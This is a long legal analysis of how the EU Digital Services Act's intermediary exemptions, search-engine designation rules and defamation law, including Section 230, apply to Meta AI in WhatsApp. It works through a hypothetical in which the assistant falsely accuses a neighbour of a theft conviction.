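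If a provider fails these conditions, national law decides whether it is liable. A court may still order a provider that meets them to stop an infringement. Article 8 prohibits imposing a general duty on these providers to monitor what they transmit or store.

Recital 29 lists interpersonal communications services as an example of mere conduits, so WhatsApp is a mere conduit when it carries Maya's message to Jakub. Article 4 also covers the brief storage needed for delivery, for instance while Jakub's phone is off. Under Recital 14, private messaging falls outside the more strictly regulated category of online platforms because the sender decides who receives the message.

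Meta AI does not inherit this status from the app. Under Article 2(2), the Act does not apply to a service that is not an intermediary, even if people reach it through one. Meta could not claim the conduit exemption for the reply in the bicycle group anyway, because its own model generated the text.

Automatic translation is harder to fit within the conduit exemption, even if telecoms law treats it as part of the messaging service. Article 4 protects a carrier only if it does not modify the information, and Recital 21 allows technical changes only if they preserve the information's integrity. If the software translated Jakub's "I borrowed the bicycle" as "I stole the bicycle", Meta could lose the exemption for that sentence even if it was providing a communications service. A rewritten draft does not raise this problem, because Maya provides the information herself when she sends it.

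### What the user puts in

The user of an assistant supplies questions, files and instructions, and the provider's model generates answers. Handling the user's input can count as hosting only if the provider stores that input at the user's request.

Tom obviously provided his question, but it is less clear whether he asked Meta to store it. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT users implicitly make such a request, because they reopen, continue and share old conversations, and the model needs the earlier messages to make sense of the later ones. The paper also points out that Recital 14 of the Act requires a "direct request" before information counts as disseminated to the public, while the definition of hosting requires only a request. Its clearest example is the custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user builds by uploading instructions and documents,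 which OpenAI keeps until the user deletes them.

A hosting service must *consist of* storage, but someone who asks about bicycle insurance wants an answer, and the record of the question is a by-product. If an implied request for storage were always enough, almost any company that kept its customers' messages would be a host. The implied-request argument therefore works well for an uploaded file or a saved chat that the user can reopen, but badly for a copy that Meta keeps to train its models, because that copy is for Meta's own purposes.

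The argument that Meta AI is a host does not work for Incognito Chat or private summaries, because the enclave keeps neither. The ordinary version of Meta AI may therefore be a host while the most private version is not. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that classification under the Act is contentious and depends partly on how a model's provider stores inputs and outputs.

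Meta should keep its liability exemption for stored prompts, even though its model processes the meaning of each question and its classifiers screen for harmful content. A host can lose the exemption if it has specific knowledge of illegal content, but under Recital 22, automatic indexing, search and recommendation do not by themselves give a provider that knowledge. Article 7 also preserves the exemption for providers that look for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith.

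The exemption is of limited use to Meta because a user's question rarely harms anyone when only a machine processes it. It would matter if a user uploaded a pirated book or someone else's medical file.

### What the assistant writes

The reply does not fit the definition of hosting because the user did not provide it. Tom gave Marsh's name and street, but the model generated the claim about a conviction. Under Recital 18, the liability exemptions do not cover information that comes from the provider itself, "including where" the provider developed it under its editorial responsibility. The word "including" suggests that the exemptions can be unavailable even if the provider did not edit the text as a newspaper would.

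Storing the reply in Tom's chat history does not make Meta a host of it, because although he may have asked Meta to keep it, he did not provide it. Even Lorente and Gardhouse, who want the Act to cover ChatGPT, accept that a model's outputs do not meet the criteria for hosting. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) concludes that generative AI as a whole probably falls outside the Act, because these systems create content rather than disseminate third parties' content.

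A company that wanted the exemption for its assistant's replies could argue that the user is their author and the model only a writing tool, because nothing would have appeared without the prompt. That is persuasive when the user supplies the substance. If Tom had written that Marsh was a convicted thief and asked for a more polite version, the accusation would be his, and Meta would have done little more than rephrase it. But Tom asked an open question. He caused the answer without providing its content, just as an interviewer causes an interviewee's answers.

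According to Förster (2026), the Munich Regional Court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI* in November 2025 that OpenAI was liable for infringing output that users had generated with their prompts. This was a first-instance judgment in copyright law.

### Is the assistant a neutral tool?

The company's other argument is that the model works automatically and nobody at Meta chooses what it writes. It draws on the EU Court of Justice's case law about neutral hosts, which the Court developed under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000. The Digital Services Act took over that directive's exemptions. Three judgments matter most:

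- ***Google France* (2010).** Advertisers had paid Google to show their links when people searched for other companies' trade marks. The Court held that Google could be an exempt host if its role was "merely technical, automatic and passive", so that it neither knew nor controlled the data it stored. Charging for the service did not make Google active. Its part in drafting the advertisements or choosing the keywords would be relevant.
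- ***L'Oréal v eBay* (2011).** L'Oréal complained about infringing goods that sellers offered on eBay. The Court held that eBay would lose the exemption for offers that it had helped to promote, or whose presentation it had helped to optimise.
- ***YouTube and Cyando* (2021).** Users had uploaded copyright works without permission. The Court held that YouTube did not take an active role merely by indexing videos automatically, offering a search function and recommending videos to users. It would need to know of specific illegal content.

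Meta could cite *YouTube and Cyando* with some justification. Recommendation algorithms influence what people see far more than passive storage does, but the Court did not treat them as enough to make the platform active. An assistant also works automatically, and Meta usually does not know what it has told Tom.

But the videos YouTube recommended came from users, as did the material in the other two cases, and the Court was examining what each company then did with it. Neutrality cannot make a provider's own text a user's. Even if the neutrality test applied, *Google France* would point against Meta, since a company that might lose its exemption by helping to draft an advertisement could hardly keep it after writing the whole reply.

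The neutrality argument is strongest for Incognito Chat, because Meta cannot read the exchange. Under Recital 18, however, a provider loses its neutral position if it has either knowledge of the information or control over it. Meta still controls what the assistant can write, through the model and its filters.

A national court has rejected the hosting argument for generated text. Two publishing companies complained that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results, falsely associated them with fraudulent businesses. Google asked the Munich Regional Court to treat it as a hosting provider, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. In its judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026), the court held that the summaries were Google's own content and that the exemptions did not apply. None of the linked pages mentioned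 the alleged connection, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

The ruling granted preliminary relief and was open to appeal, so it does not settle EU law. Its reasoning still fits Marsh's case closely. The model added a damaging fact that neither the user nor any source had supplied.

### Should the exemption cover replies anyway?

Scholars disagree more about what the Act should cover than about what it does cover. Philipp Hacker and co-authors argued in 2023 that the definition of hosting cannot cover large generative models, because the model rather than the user produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse report that Hacker and his co-authors relied on *L'Oréal v eBay*, reasoning that if a company can lose its neutral status by promoting a user's content, it should all the more lose it by generating the content. Hacker and his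 co-authors wanted legislators to extend the Act's main moderation rules to these models, including the procedure for reporting illegal content.

In *Is it a Platform?*, Botero Arcila (2023) thought that Europe could start with its existing content moderation law, because many of the risks concern the information people receive. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, she acknowledged that search engines do not fit neatly into any of the three intermediary categories, but considered hosting the most likely. She also compared ChatGPT, which stores queries and user data on its servers, with Google's advertising service in *Google France*.

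Lorente and Gardhouse build on that comparison. The Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service, and Article 3(g) lists only three kinds of intermediary, so a search engine must be one of them. Search engines store queries to personalise results, so hosting is the best match. They then classify ChatGPT as a host that is partly a search engine and partly an online platform.

This is compatible with what Hacker and his colleagues say about replies. Lorente and Gardhouse base their argument on prompts and custom GPTs, and think a narrow focus on output distracts from where the risks arise. That may be true when a user uploads harmful instructions to a public custom GPT, but it is not true for Marsh, who has no complaint about Tom's question.

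The Commission has since accepted that an assistant can fall within the Act. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* suggests that designating it as a platform would have given OpenAI a liability shield. Any such shield would have been limited, since a platform too is exempt only for information that its users provide.

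In *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo concede that users supply only the prompt and that generating a reply looks like providing content. They nevertheless favour giving AI companies a host's liability exemption for what their models write, if the companies take on the Act's duties to assess risks and deal with illegal content. This would spare companies strict liability for the output of a system they cannot fully predict, and it would help smaller companies most.

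The practical argument for the bargain is that Meta cannot have people check every reply, any more than YouTube can have them check every video. But the usual exemption leaves the victim someone else to pursue. Under Recital 27, people harmed by illegal content should try where possible to settle the matter without the intermediary, and the users who supplied the content may be liable for it. If Ines had invented the conviction, Marsh could sue Ines, but when the model generates the false claim, an exemption for Meta might leave him with nobody to sue. The Munich court gave this gap as a reason for refusing Google the protection that German courts had developed for search engines.

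Legislators could also impose the duties without granting the exemption. Marsh would then have a quick procedure for complaints and would keep his claim if the procedure failed. Offering the exemption as an incentive is harder to justify for Meta than for a small company, though the Act could limit it to small companies.

Outside the exemption, Meta would also lose Article 8's protection from general monitoring duties for the assistant's replies. An authority could then require Meta to filter what its model generates without requiring it to read the encrypted messages that Tom, Ines, Maya and Jakub send one another. Meta's classifiers already filter the model's output inside the enclave.

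### Can Peter Marsh send a notice?

Article 16 requires hosting providers to let anyone report illegal content electronically. Suppose Ines shows Marsh the reply on her phone, and he decides to report it. A valid notice has to contain

- an explanation of why the content is illegal;
- its exact electronic location, such as a web address, with further details if necessary;
- his name and email address; and
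- a statement that he believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

The second item is a problem because a message in a private group has no web address. The Act allows for this by letting notices vary with the type of service, so Marsh could send a screenshot with the date, the time and Tom's phone number. He could also attach an official certificate showing that he has no convictions. This would help because a notice gives a host knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality without detailed legal examination.

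He also has to choose the right recipient, and several people and companies may hold a copy:

- **WhatsApp's messaging service** delivered the reply. As a mere conduit, it need not offer a notice procedure, and it keeps no copy once delivery is complete.
- **Meta, as the provider of Meta AI**, may have stored both Tom's question and the reply. If it is a host, its duties under Article 16 clearly cover the question, which is lawful. They do not clearly cover the reply, which is the part Marsh objects to.
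- **The four friends** have the message on their phones and can delete it. Recital 27 suggests that group moderators should help to keep illegal content from spreading, but it mainly has large groups in mind, and it creates no duty.
- **A cloud storage company** may hold a backup of one of the phones. It would be a host, though it may not be able to read the backup.

Marsh should therefore write to Meta as the company behind the assistant, and ask the friends to delete the message. Meta may well accept his complaint through the form it uses for other content, but he should not present the assistant's reply as someone else's post. His claim against Meta as the source does not depend on Article 16. The Digital Services Act also does not affect his GDPR rights.

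If Meta agrees with him, it can delete what is on its servers, but it cannot search four phones for a message. Under Recital 51, a host that cannot remove an item for technical reasons should inform the person who complained. Unlike a true conduit, Meta sent the reply itself, so it might be able to post a correction or withdraw the reply, just as WhatsApp users can delete messages they have sent. No hosting provision requires Meta to build such a function for the assistant, but a court that treated the reply as Meta's own statement might order something similar.

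Notice and action works on stored items, but an assistant writes a new text each time, so removing one copy would not stop it from repeating an accusation to the next person who asks. For example, the Munich publishers' lawyer complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process the email and referred the publishers to its online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Google later argued that a revision of its system had removed the texts, but the court thought they might recur.

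Marsh would have a clearer procedure if Tom had asked another company's assistant. That company would be WhatsApp's user and would have provided the text. Meta would have to rely on the hosting exemption for any copy that its business interface kept after delivery. After a sufficiently clear notice from Marsh, Meta would have to delete that copy quickly or risk liability. Marsh could pursue the other company for writing the text.

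Whichever company he chooses, the exemption would not stop a court from ordering it to end the infringement. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the Munich court pointed out that Article 6(4) preserves that power.

### The duties that come with hosting

Some of the Act's duties apply to every intermediary, so WhatsApp already has them, while others apply only to hosting services. If the ordinary Meta AI chat is a hosting service, Meta can perform most of the hosting duties. For a chat processed in the enclave, several of those duties would be impossible to perform or pointless.

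| Duty | Ordinary Meta AI chat | Incognito Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points for authorities and users (Articles 11 and 12) | Easy, but users must have an alternative to automated tools, so Meta AI cannot be the only complaints desk | The same |
| Terms that explain restrictions and moderation (Article 14) | Easy | Easy, since Meta sets the restrictions in advance |
| Yearly report on moderation (Article 15) | Feasible | Meta can describe its classifiers but cannot count what they block |
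| Notice and action (Article 16) | Feasible for stored prompts and files | Meta has nothing to remove |
| Reasons for restricting content or accounts (Article 17) | Feasible | Meta does not know whom to inform |
| Reporting suspected crimes that threaten life or safety (Article 18) | Feasible once Meta is aware | Possible only if a user reports the exchange |

Meta would have to make the notice procedure both available and easy to find. In July, a German higher regional court held that Article 16 also serves to protect consumers (OLG Bamberg, 2026).

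The duty to give reasons under Article 17 applies when a host removes or hides something that a user provided, or suspends the user's account. If Meta AI declines to discuss Marsh, Meta has restricted nothing that Tom supplied and owes him no explanation under that article. Meta would owe him one if it deleted a file he had uploaded or blocked his account because of what he had asked.

Article 18 could have the most serious consequences for users. If Tom told Jakub on WhatsApp that he was going to attack Marsh, Meta could not read the message and, as a conduit, would have no duty to report it. If Tom instead told Meta AI in an ordinary chat, and Meta became aware of the threat, the company would have to inform the police or judicial authorities promptly. Under Article 8, Meta need not search its chats for such threats. But its classifiers may flag one, and the Act does not specify whether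 a flag that no employee has seen makes the company "aware".

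## Is the assistant a search engine or an online platform?

The Digital Services Act imposes its heaviest duties on online platforms and online search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of its population. In 2026 the European Commission applied these duties to WhatsApp because of its public Channels, and to ChatGPT because it searches the web. Meta AI is built into WhatsApp and works much like ChatGPT, but the Commission has not designated it as either kind of service.

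Under the Commission's reasoning about ChatGPT, Meta AI is probably an online search engine when it searches the web for someone. It is not an online platform, because its conversations are private. A public gallery of user-built chatbots would come much closer to being one.

### The two definitions

Under Article 3(i), an online platform is a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public at their request. Under Recital 14, "the public" means a potentially unlimited number of people. If people must join a group to see the information, it is public only when the service admits them automatically, without anyone choosing who gets in. Information shared in Tom's bicycle group is therefore not public, because somebody chose its four members. Article 3(i) also excludes publishing that is only a minor feature of another service and cannot be used without that service.

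Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* sets out the definition of an online search engine in Article 3(j). It is an intermediary service that

- lets users enter queries on any subject, as a keyword, voice request, phrase or other input;
- uses them to search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language; and
- returns results "in any format" that contains related information.

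The definition of a search engine does not require dissemination to the public. Google Search also answers each person separately, so an assistant that replies in private can be a search engine even though it cannot be a platform. Scholars still disagree about whether search engines are hosting services, but the Commission designated Google Search and Bing as very large online search engines in 2023.

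### What a very large service must do

Providers of platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly EU users every six months. Once a service reaches 45 million, the Commission can designate it, and the provider then has four months to meet these additional duties:

- **Risk assessment (Article 34).** At least once a year, the provider must assess the "systemic risks" that its service creates. They include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and users' well-being. It must also do this before launching a function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
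- **Mitigation (Article 35).** The provider must take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it finds.
- **Audit (Article 37).** Independent auditors check its compliance every year.
- **Advertising (Article 39).** It must keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows.
- **Researcher access (Article 40).** Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers can use whatever is publicly accessible on the service.

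Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

These duties concern a company's systems and do not settle individual complaints. Peter Marsh could not use Article 34 to get the accusation against him corrected. But if Article 34 applied to Meta AI, Meta would have to consider whether its model tends to invent criminal records for private individuals, and reduce the risk if it does.

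### WhatsApp and its Channels

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission designated WhatsApp as a very large online platform. The Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) calls the app a "hybrid service" that combines private messaging with an online platform. The platform is Channels, which lets people broadcast updates to a wide audience. WhatsApp reported 39.7 million monthly EU users of Channels for the first half of 2024, and the Commission's register now lists 51.7 million.

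Private messages and calls remain "explicitly excluded from the scope of an online platform". WhatsApp's messaging is still a mere conduit under the Digital Services Act, so *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA* (Lacourt, 2026) goes too far in describing private messages and calls as outside the Act altogether.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *As WhatsApp Evolves — Now With Ads — So Should the Rules* (2025) urged regulators to treat WhatsApp as a bundle of features, including Channels, the business interface and the AI chatbot. The Commission later split the app by feature, but its announcement classifies only Channels and private messaging and does not mention the chatbot.

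### ChatGPT and its web search

The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. Its announcement, quoted by Pinsent Masons, describes an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". It is "hence" a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of the search function in the EU for the six months to March 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a figure of 185.6 million for the six months to September. The additional duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

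The Commission has published very little of its reasoning. On 6 November its register still marked the full decisions on WhatsApp and ChatGPT as "not yet available", so lawyers are working from short announcements. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designations in the EU courts, but there is no sign so far that OpenAI has done the same.

### Can a chatbot be a search engine?

The case for the Commission's view starts with the words "in any format" in Article 3(j), since a written answer based on web pages is a format too. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for the designation six months before it happened, points out that the definition does not require a search engine to return links.

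Recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, supports treating an assistant that searches the web as a search engine. It calls for a technology-neutral interpretation of the Digital Services Act and gives the example of a chatbot that "performs searches of, in principle, all websites", adds the results to its existing knowledge and produces a single answer. This closely describes ChatGPT's search function. A recital in one law cannot change a definition in another, but the same institutions adopted both laws within two years, so the recital is good evidence of what they understood a search engine to be.

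Some websites block OpenAI's crawler, but this doesn't matter much. Lorente and Gardhouse note that Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, and the words "in principle" allow for such gaps.

Google and Bing now put AI-written summaries in their search results. This weakens the objection that ChatGPT is not a search engine because it writes something new, while a search engine helps people find what others have written. Google Search is a designated search engine, and the Munich court still treated its summaries as Google's own content. A company can therefore provide a search engine under the Act and also be responsible for what its model writes.

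A more serious objection is that many chats involve no search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46% for the share of ChatGPT queries that use the search function, so roughly half rely on the model alone. They would count these as searches too. They argue that a model trained on much of the internet has compressed it into its parameters, and research suggests that the model retrieves some facts from those parameters in a way that resembles a lookup.

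Classifying a model that answers from its parameters as a search engine stretches the definition too far. Article 3(j) refers to searches of websites, and such a model does not consult any. It usually cannot trace a statement to a source, and it cannot find a page that appeared after its training. Recital 119 does not support this classification either, because it covers a chatbot only "to the extent that" it performs searches.

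The Act also seems to assume that a search engine consults an index, an organised record of web pages. Article 3(q) counts as active users of a search engine only those who submit a query and see information that is "indexed and presented" on its interface. This is a minor obstacle to classifying ChatGPT's search function as a search engine, since it relies partly on outside search providers that have indexes, but a larger one for chats in which ChatGPT doesn't search.

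The point about indexing affects which users count towards the 45 million threshold. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, because the model itself decides when to search. OpenAI counts only users of its search features. ChatGPT is far above the threshold by either method, but the choice of method could determine whether a smaller assistant is designated.

### Does the designation cover conversation?

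Dividing WhatsApp by feature is fairly easy because channels and private chats are separate places in the app. ChatGPT is harder to divide because one reply may use a web search and the next reply in the same thread may not. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election, where asking for the candidates' names should fall under the designation but discussing whom to vote for may not.

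Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Digital Services Act, criticised the result. She said ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine" and that the Act's strongest obligations do not address the risks of the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency and addictive design.

The structure of the Act adds to her concern. Article 25, which bans manipulative interfaces, and Article 28, which protects minors, apply to online platforms of almost any size but not to search engines. If a service is only a search engine, the Commission has to address these problems mainly through the risk assessment, so the scope of that assessment matters a great deal.

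Article 34 of the DSA requires a provider to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the chat function could be one of these related systems. Even if it is not, they think the Commission can examine how OpenAI trains its model and how the model chooses sources, since both affect the answers that search users receive.

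The Commission's treatment of other apps limits this argument. It designated Snapchat for its social network and WhatsApp for Channels, but neither for private messaging. If sharing an app were enough to make two functions related, those designations would also cover the private messages that the Commission left out.

ChatGPT's two functions are much closer than that, because the same model writes the answers with and without search. If it tends to flatter users or make up facts, it will probably do so in both. OpenAI should therefore have to assess the model's general behaviour. It is less clear that OpenAI must assess the risks that worry Schaldemose most, which are specific to long personal conversations without searches. If the full decision does not settle this, the Commission's first formal request for information to OpenAI should show how broadly the Commission reads the designation.

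### Applying this to Meta AI in WhatsApp

Meta AI can also search the web when it answers a question. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* interprets the ChatGPT designation as applying a functional test, under which a chatbot that can search the web is a search engine whatever its provider calls it. On that reading, Meta AI is already an online search engine, even if it is too small for the additional duties.

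The same test excludes some of the assistant's other work. To write a private summary of forty messages, the assistant searches Maya's chat and not the web, and it rewrites a draft without searching at all.

If Meta AI is a search engine, Meta has to publish Meta AI's EU user numbers, but it does not seem to do so. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists user figures for the company's "online platforms" and does not mention Meta AI. In March 2026, WhatsApp's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* listed user figures only for Channels. Meta may believe that its assistant is not a search engine, but that position became harder to defend after the Commission designated ChatGPT.

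The Commission does not have to wait for Meta to publish its user numbers. Article 24(3) lets it ask for them, and Article 33 lets it rely on other information. Its register shows that it has already determined user numbers itself for Pornhub.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Meta AI reaches 45 million users. WhatsApp has 37 million users in Italy alone, so a modest share of its European users would be enough. But the total could be much lower if it includes only people whose questions trigger a web search. It would be higher if the Commission treated the assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram and Meta's other apps as one service. Incognito Chat makes counting harder, because Meta designed it so that the company cannot tell who is asking.

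The Commission has said little about Meta AI specifically. When Meta brought the assistant to Europe in March 2025, the Commission was still waiting for the information it needed to assess how the Act applied, according to Stieffatre in *Meta rolls out new artificial intelligence functionalities in EU*. According to the article, Meta had to provide a risk assessment before launching new functions. Facebook and Instagram already had that duty then, but WhatsApp did not until 2026. In autumn 2025, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that large language models could fall under the Act but that this needed a "case-by-case" analysis, GDN Online reported.

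### Could the Channels designation cover the assistant?

The Commission might instead try to regulate Meta AI under WhatsApp's existing designation, as a system related to Channels. Its treatment of Grok, the assistant on the social network X, is a partial precedent. On the day it designated WhatsApp, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems. X was already a very large platform, so the Commission did not have to classify Grok separately.

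But Grok can post its replies publicly on X, where they add to the platform's own risks. Meta AI answers Tom in a private thread or in a group chat with three friends, and its answers don't pass through Channels. The connection to Channels would be closer if the assistant recommended channels or summarised their posts. Otherwise, the argument for including the assistant in the designation has the same flaw as an argument for including private messaging.

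Designating the assistant separately as a search engine would therefore be the more natural route. In the bicycle group, a false report that Marsh had a conviction would then be part of the search service if Meta AI had searched the web for Marsh's name, but on a narrow reading the same accusation would fall outside the designation if Meta AI had made it up without searching. The rules should not encourage Meta to make its assistant search less, since searching gives the model some chance of getting the facts right. This is a good practical reason to treat the whole model as part of the service under assessment.

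Meta could carry out most of the additional duties while protecting users' privacy. Both Meta and auditors could assess the assistant's risks by asking the model test questions, without reading anyone's chats. Researchers would have more difficulty, because the assistant's replies are not publicly accessible and there would be no stored Incognito Chat conversations to request. They would have to rely on their own tests and on whatever Meta records about its filters.

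A user could also have two assistants in the same chat list under different rules. The Commission's order of June 2026 requires Meta to let outside assistants back into WhatsApp. If OpenAI offered ChatGPT there with web search, it would struggle to argue that its designation covered only its own app. Meta AI would have none of the additional duties until the Commission designated it.

Search-engine status may also matter under the Digital Markets Act, which lists online search engines among its core platform services. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT is no longer far-fetched, if OpenAI meets the Act's thresholds. The status can also help chatbot providers get search data. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to share such data with competitors, and chatbots with a search function can qualify for access if they meet the Act's own definition of a search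 engine, according to Search Engine Journal.

### Characters that users build

An assistant comes closest to being an online platform when users can build their own versions of it and offer them to everyone. Lorente and Gardhouse make this argument about custom GPTs, which paying ChatGPT users can list for any registered user to find. They conclude that most custom GPTs meet the definition of an online platform, even if few people use them, because the test in Recital 14 is whether information is available, not how many people see it.

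They do not think that ordinary prompts qualify. A ChatGPT user can share a conversation through a link, but there is no public directory where strangers could find it. They point out that Meta went further in 2025 with a public feed of people's conversations with its chatbot, which arguably brought that service within the definition. But Meta AI threads in WhatsApp stay between the user and Meta, or within the group.

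Suppose that WhatsApp added a gallery of user-made characters, and Ines published one called "Neighbourhood Watch", whose public description says that Peter Marsh steals bicycles. Ines supplied that description, Meta stores it at her request, and anyone browsing the gallery can read it. Meta would be running an online platform for this page, as it does for Channels. It could hardly argue that the gallery is a minor feature that cannot work without WhatsApp, since the gallery could easily have its own app.

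The classification is less clear if Ines puts the accusation only in the character's hidden instructions. Users would never see her text, only replies that the model bases on it. Meta could argue that it is a host but not a platform for the instructions, because it stores them without disseminating them. The counterargument is that their substance reaches the public whenever the character repeats it. This is convincing when the character tells everyone who asks that Marsh steals bicycles, because that accusation came from Ines, but not when the character adds a 2019 conviction that she never mentioned.

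Platform status would help Marsh when Ines is the source. He could send Meta a notice with the character's exact location, which he cannot do for a message in a private group. If Meta refused to act, Article 20 would let him use Meta's internal complaints system, and Article 21 would let him take the dispute to an independent body. The ban on manipulative interfaces and the rules protecting minors would also apply to the gallery, whether or not it reached 45 million users.

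## Is the assistant's provider the publisher of its answers?

The EU's hosting exemption does not cover the sentence that Meta's model wrote about Peter Marsh, but Marsh still needs a claim under national law to hold Meta liable. The obvious one is defamation, which protects people against false statements that damage their reputation. Marsh can bring it only against someone who published the statement.

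Meta is most probably the publisher of the accusation. Its system composed the accusation and delivered it to four people, and nobody had made it before. However, publishing a falsehood does not always lead to liability. An American court would also require Marsh to prove that Meta was at fault, while a German court could order Meta to stop without finding it at fault.

### Publication to one person

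In defamation law, publishing means communicating a statement to at least one person other than its subject. If Tom asks the assistant about Marsh in a direct chat, the reply is published when Tom reads it. If Marsh asks about himself and gets the same answer, he ordinarily has no claim because nobody else has seen it, though he would have good reason to suspect that others had received something similar.

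In the group mention, Tom, Ines, Maya and Jakub all read the accusation, which makes publication easy to show. The size of the audience matters more to the question of harm. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks this will be difficult if only one person read an assistant's answer and did not believe it. Marsh has a better case, because the four people who read the accusation were deciding whether to trust him with their bicycles. If they turned down his garage and warned the street about him, the harm could be serious even with so few readers.

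A private summary can also defame someone. Suppose Jakub writes that Marsh "was never convicted of anything" and the summary leaves out "never". Only Maya reads it, but one reader other than Marsh is enough for defamation.

### Meta, the app or Tom

Meta both delivers the group's messages and writes the assistant's replies. Delivering the messages does not make it less responsible for the replies, just as a newspaper that owns its delivery vans is still responsible for its articles.

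Tom is a less likely defendant. He knew that the whole group would see the answer, so Marsh could argue that Tom caused the publication. But Tom only asked whether they could trust Marsh, and he had no reason to expect the assistant to invent a crime. He would be at greater legal risk if he repeated the accusation to another neighbour. Under English law, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is generally liable for it as if they had made it, and Tom could not defend himself by naming the assistant as his source.

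If an outside assistant had answered, the company that runs it would be the natural publisher. Companies have tried to avoid this by describing their chatbots as third parties. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case in which a German cosmetic-medicine business's website chatbot falsely called its two doctors specialists in aesthetic medicine. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors, who manage the company, responsible for the claim. According to the law firm CMS, the court would have reached the same result even if the business had given the chatbot only correct data. The case concerned misleading advertising, not defamation, and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. By the same reasoning, Tom's insurer would be responsible for its chatbot's answers, whichever company built the model.

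### Publishing without knowing

The best objection to calling Meta a publisher is that publishers choose what they publish. An editor can read an article before it goes to print, but nobody at Meta saw the sentence about Marsh, and in Incognito Chat nobody there could have seen it.

English case law supports both answers. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had printed a comic sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones, whom its writer believed to be imaginary. A real barrister of that name sued and won, and the House of Lords held that the newspaper's intentions were irrelevant. A provider whose model generates a false accusation of crime against a user's neighbour is in a similar position. Unlike the newspaper, however, the provider has not chosen the words. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), the High Court held that Google was not the publisher of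 a search snippet because its software had produced the snippet without human input.

Meta could rely on *Designtechnica*, but the snippet in that case repeated words from somebody else's website, and the person who wrote them could also have been sued, whereas nobody else wrote the accusation against Marsh. Tedone still counts who the publisher is among the most difficult questions for English courts.

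Meta's ignorance is more relevant to fault than to publication, which American law treats as separate questions. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public figure has had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person such as Marsh generally needs to prove only negligence. A company that took reasonable care can therefore be the publisher of a false statement and still avoid liability.

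A 2025 California law, AB 316, rules out one version of the ignorance argument. According to DLA Piper, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else shared the blame.

### Section 230 and the material-contribution test

In the United States, Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 could end Marsh's claim before a court considered fault. It bars courts from treating providers and users of "interactive computer services", such as websites and apps, as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, wholly or partly, for creating or developing the information.

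Section 230 protection in the United States is broader than the European hosting exemption. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), it has generally covered a company that leaves a defamatory post online after the victim complains. It does not cover the company's own statements, and a company and a user can both be responsible for the same statement.

Courts usually decide whether a company helped to develop a user's content by asking whether it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com required people seeking a flatmate to state their sex and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect this part of the service but did protect the open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked.

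The court also gave an example that could apply to AI summaries. A website that corrects a user's spelling keeps its immunity, but one that deletes "not" from a message saying that somebody did not steal an artwork loses it, because the deletion makes the message libelous.

| What happens in the chat | Meta's likely position under the test |
|---|---|
| Ines types the accusation herself | Protected, because Ines supplied it |
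| Tom writes that Marsh is a thief and asks the assistant for a politer version | Probably protected, because the accusation came from Tom |
| A summary turns Jakub's denial into an accusation | Not protected, because the change creates the falsehood |
| Meta AI invents the conviction | Not protected, because no user supplied it |
| An outside assistant invents the conviction | Protected as the carrier, while the other company is not |

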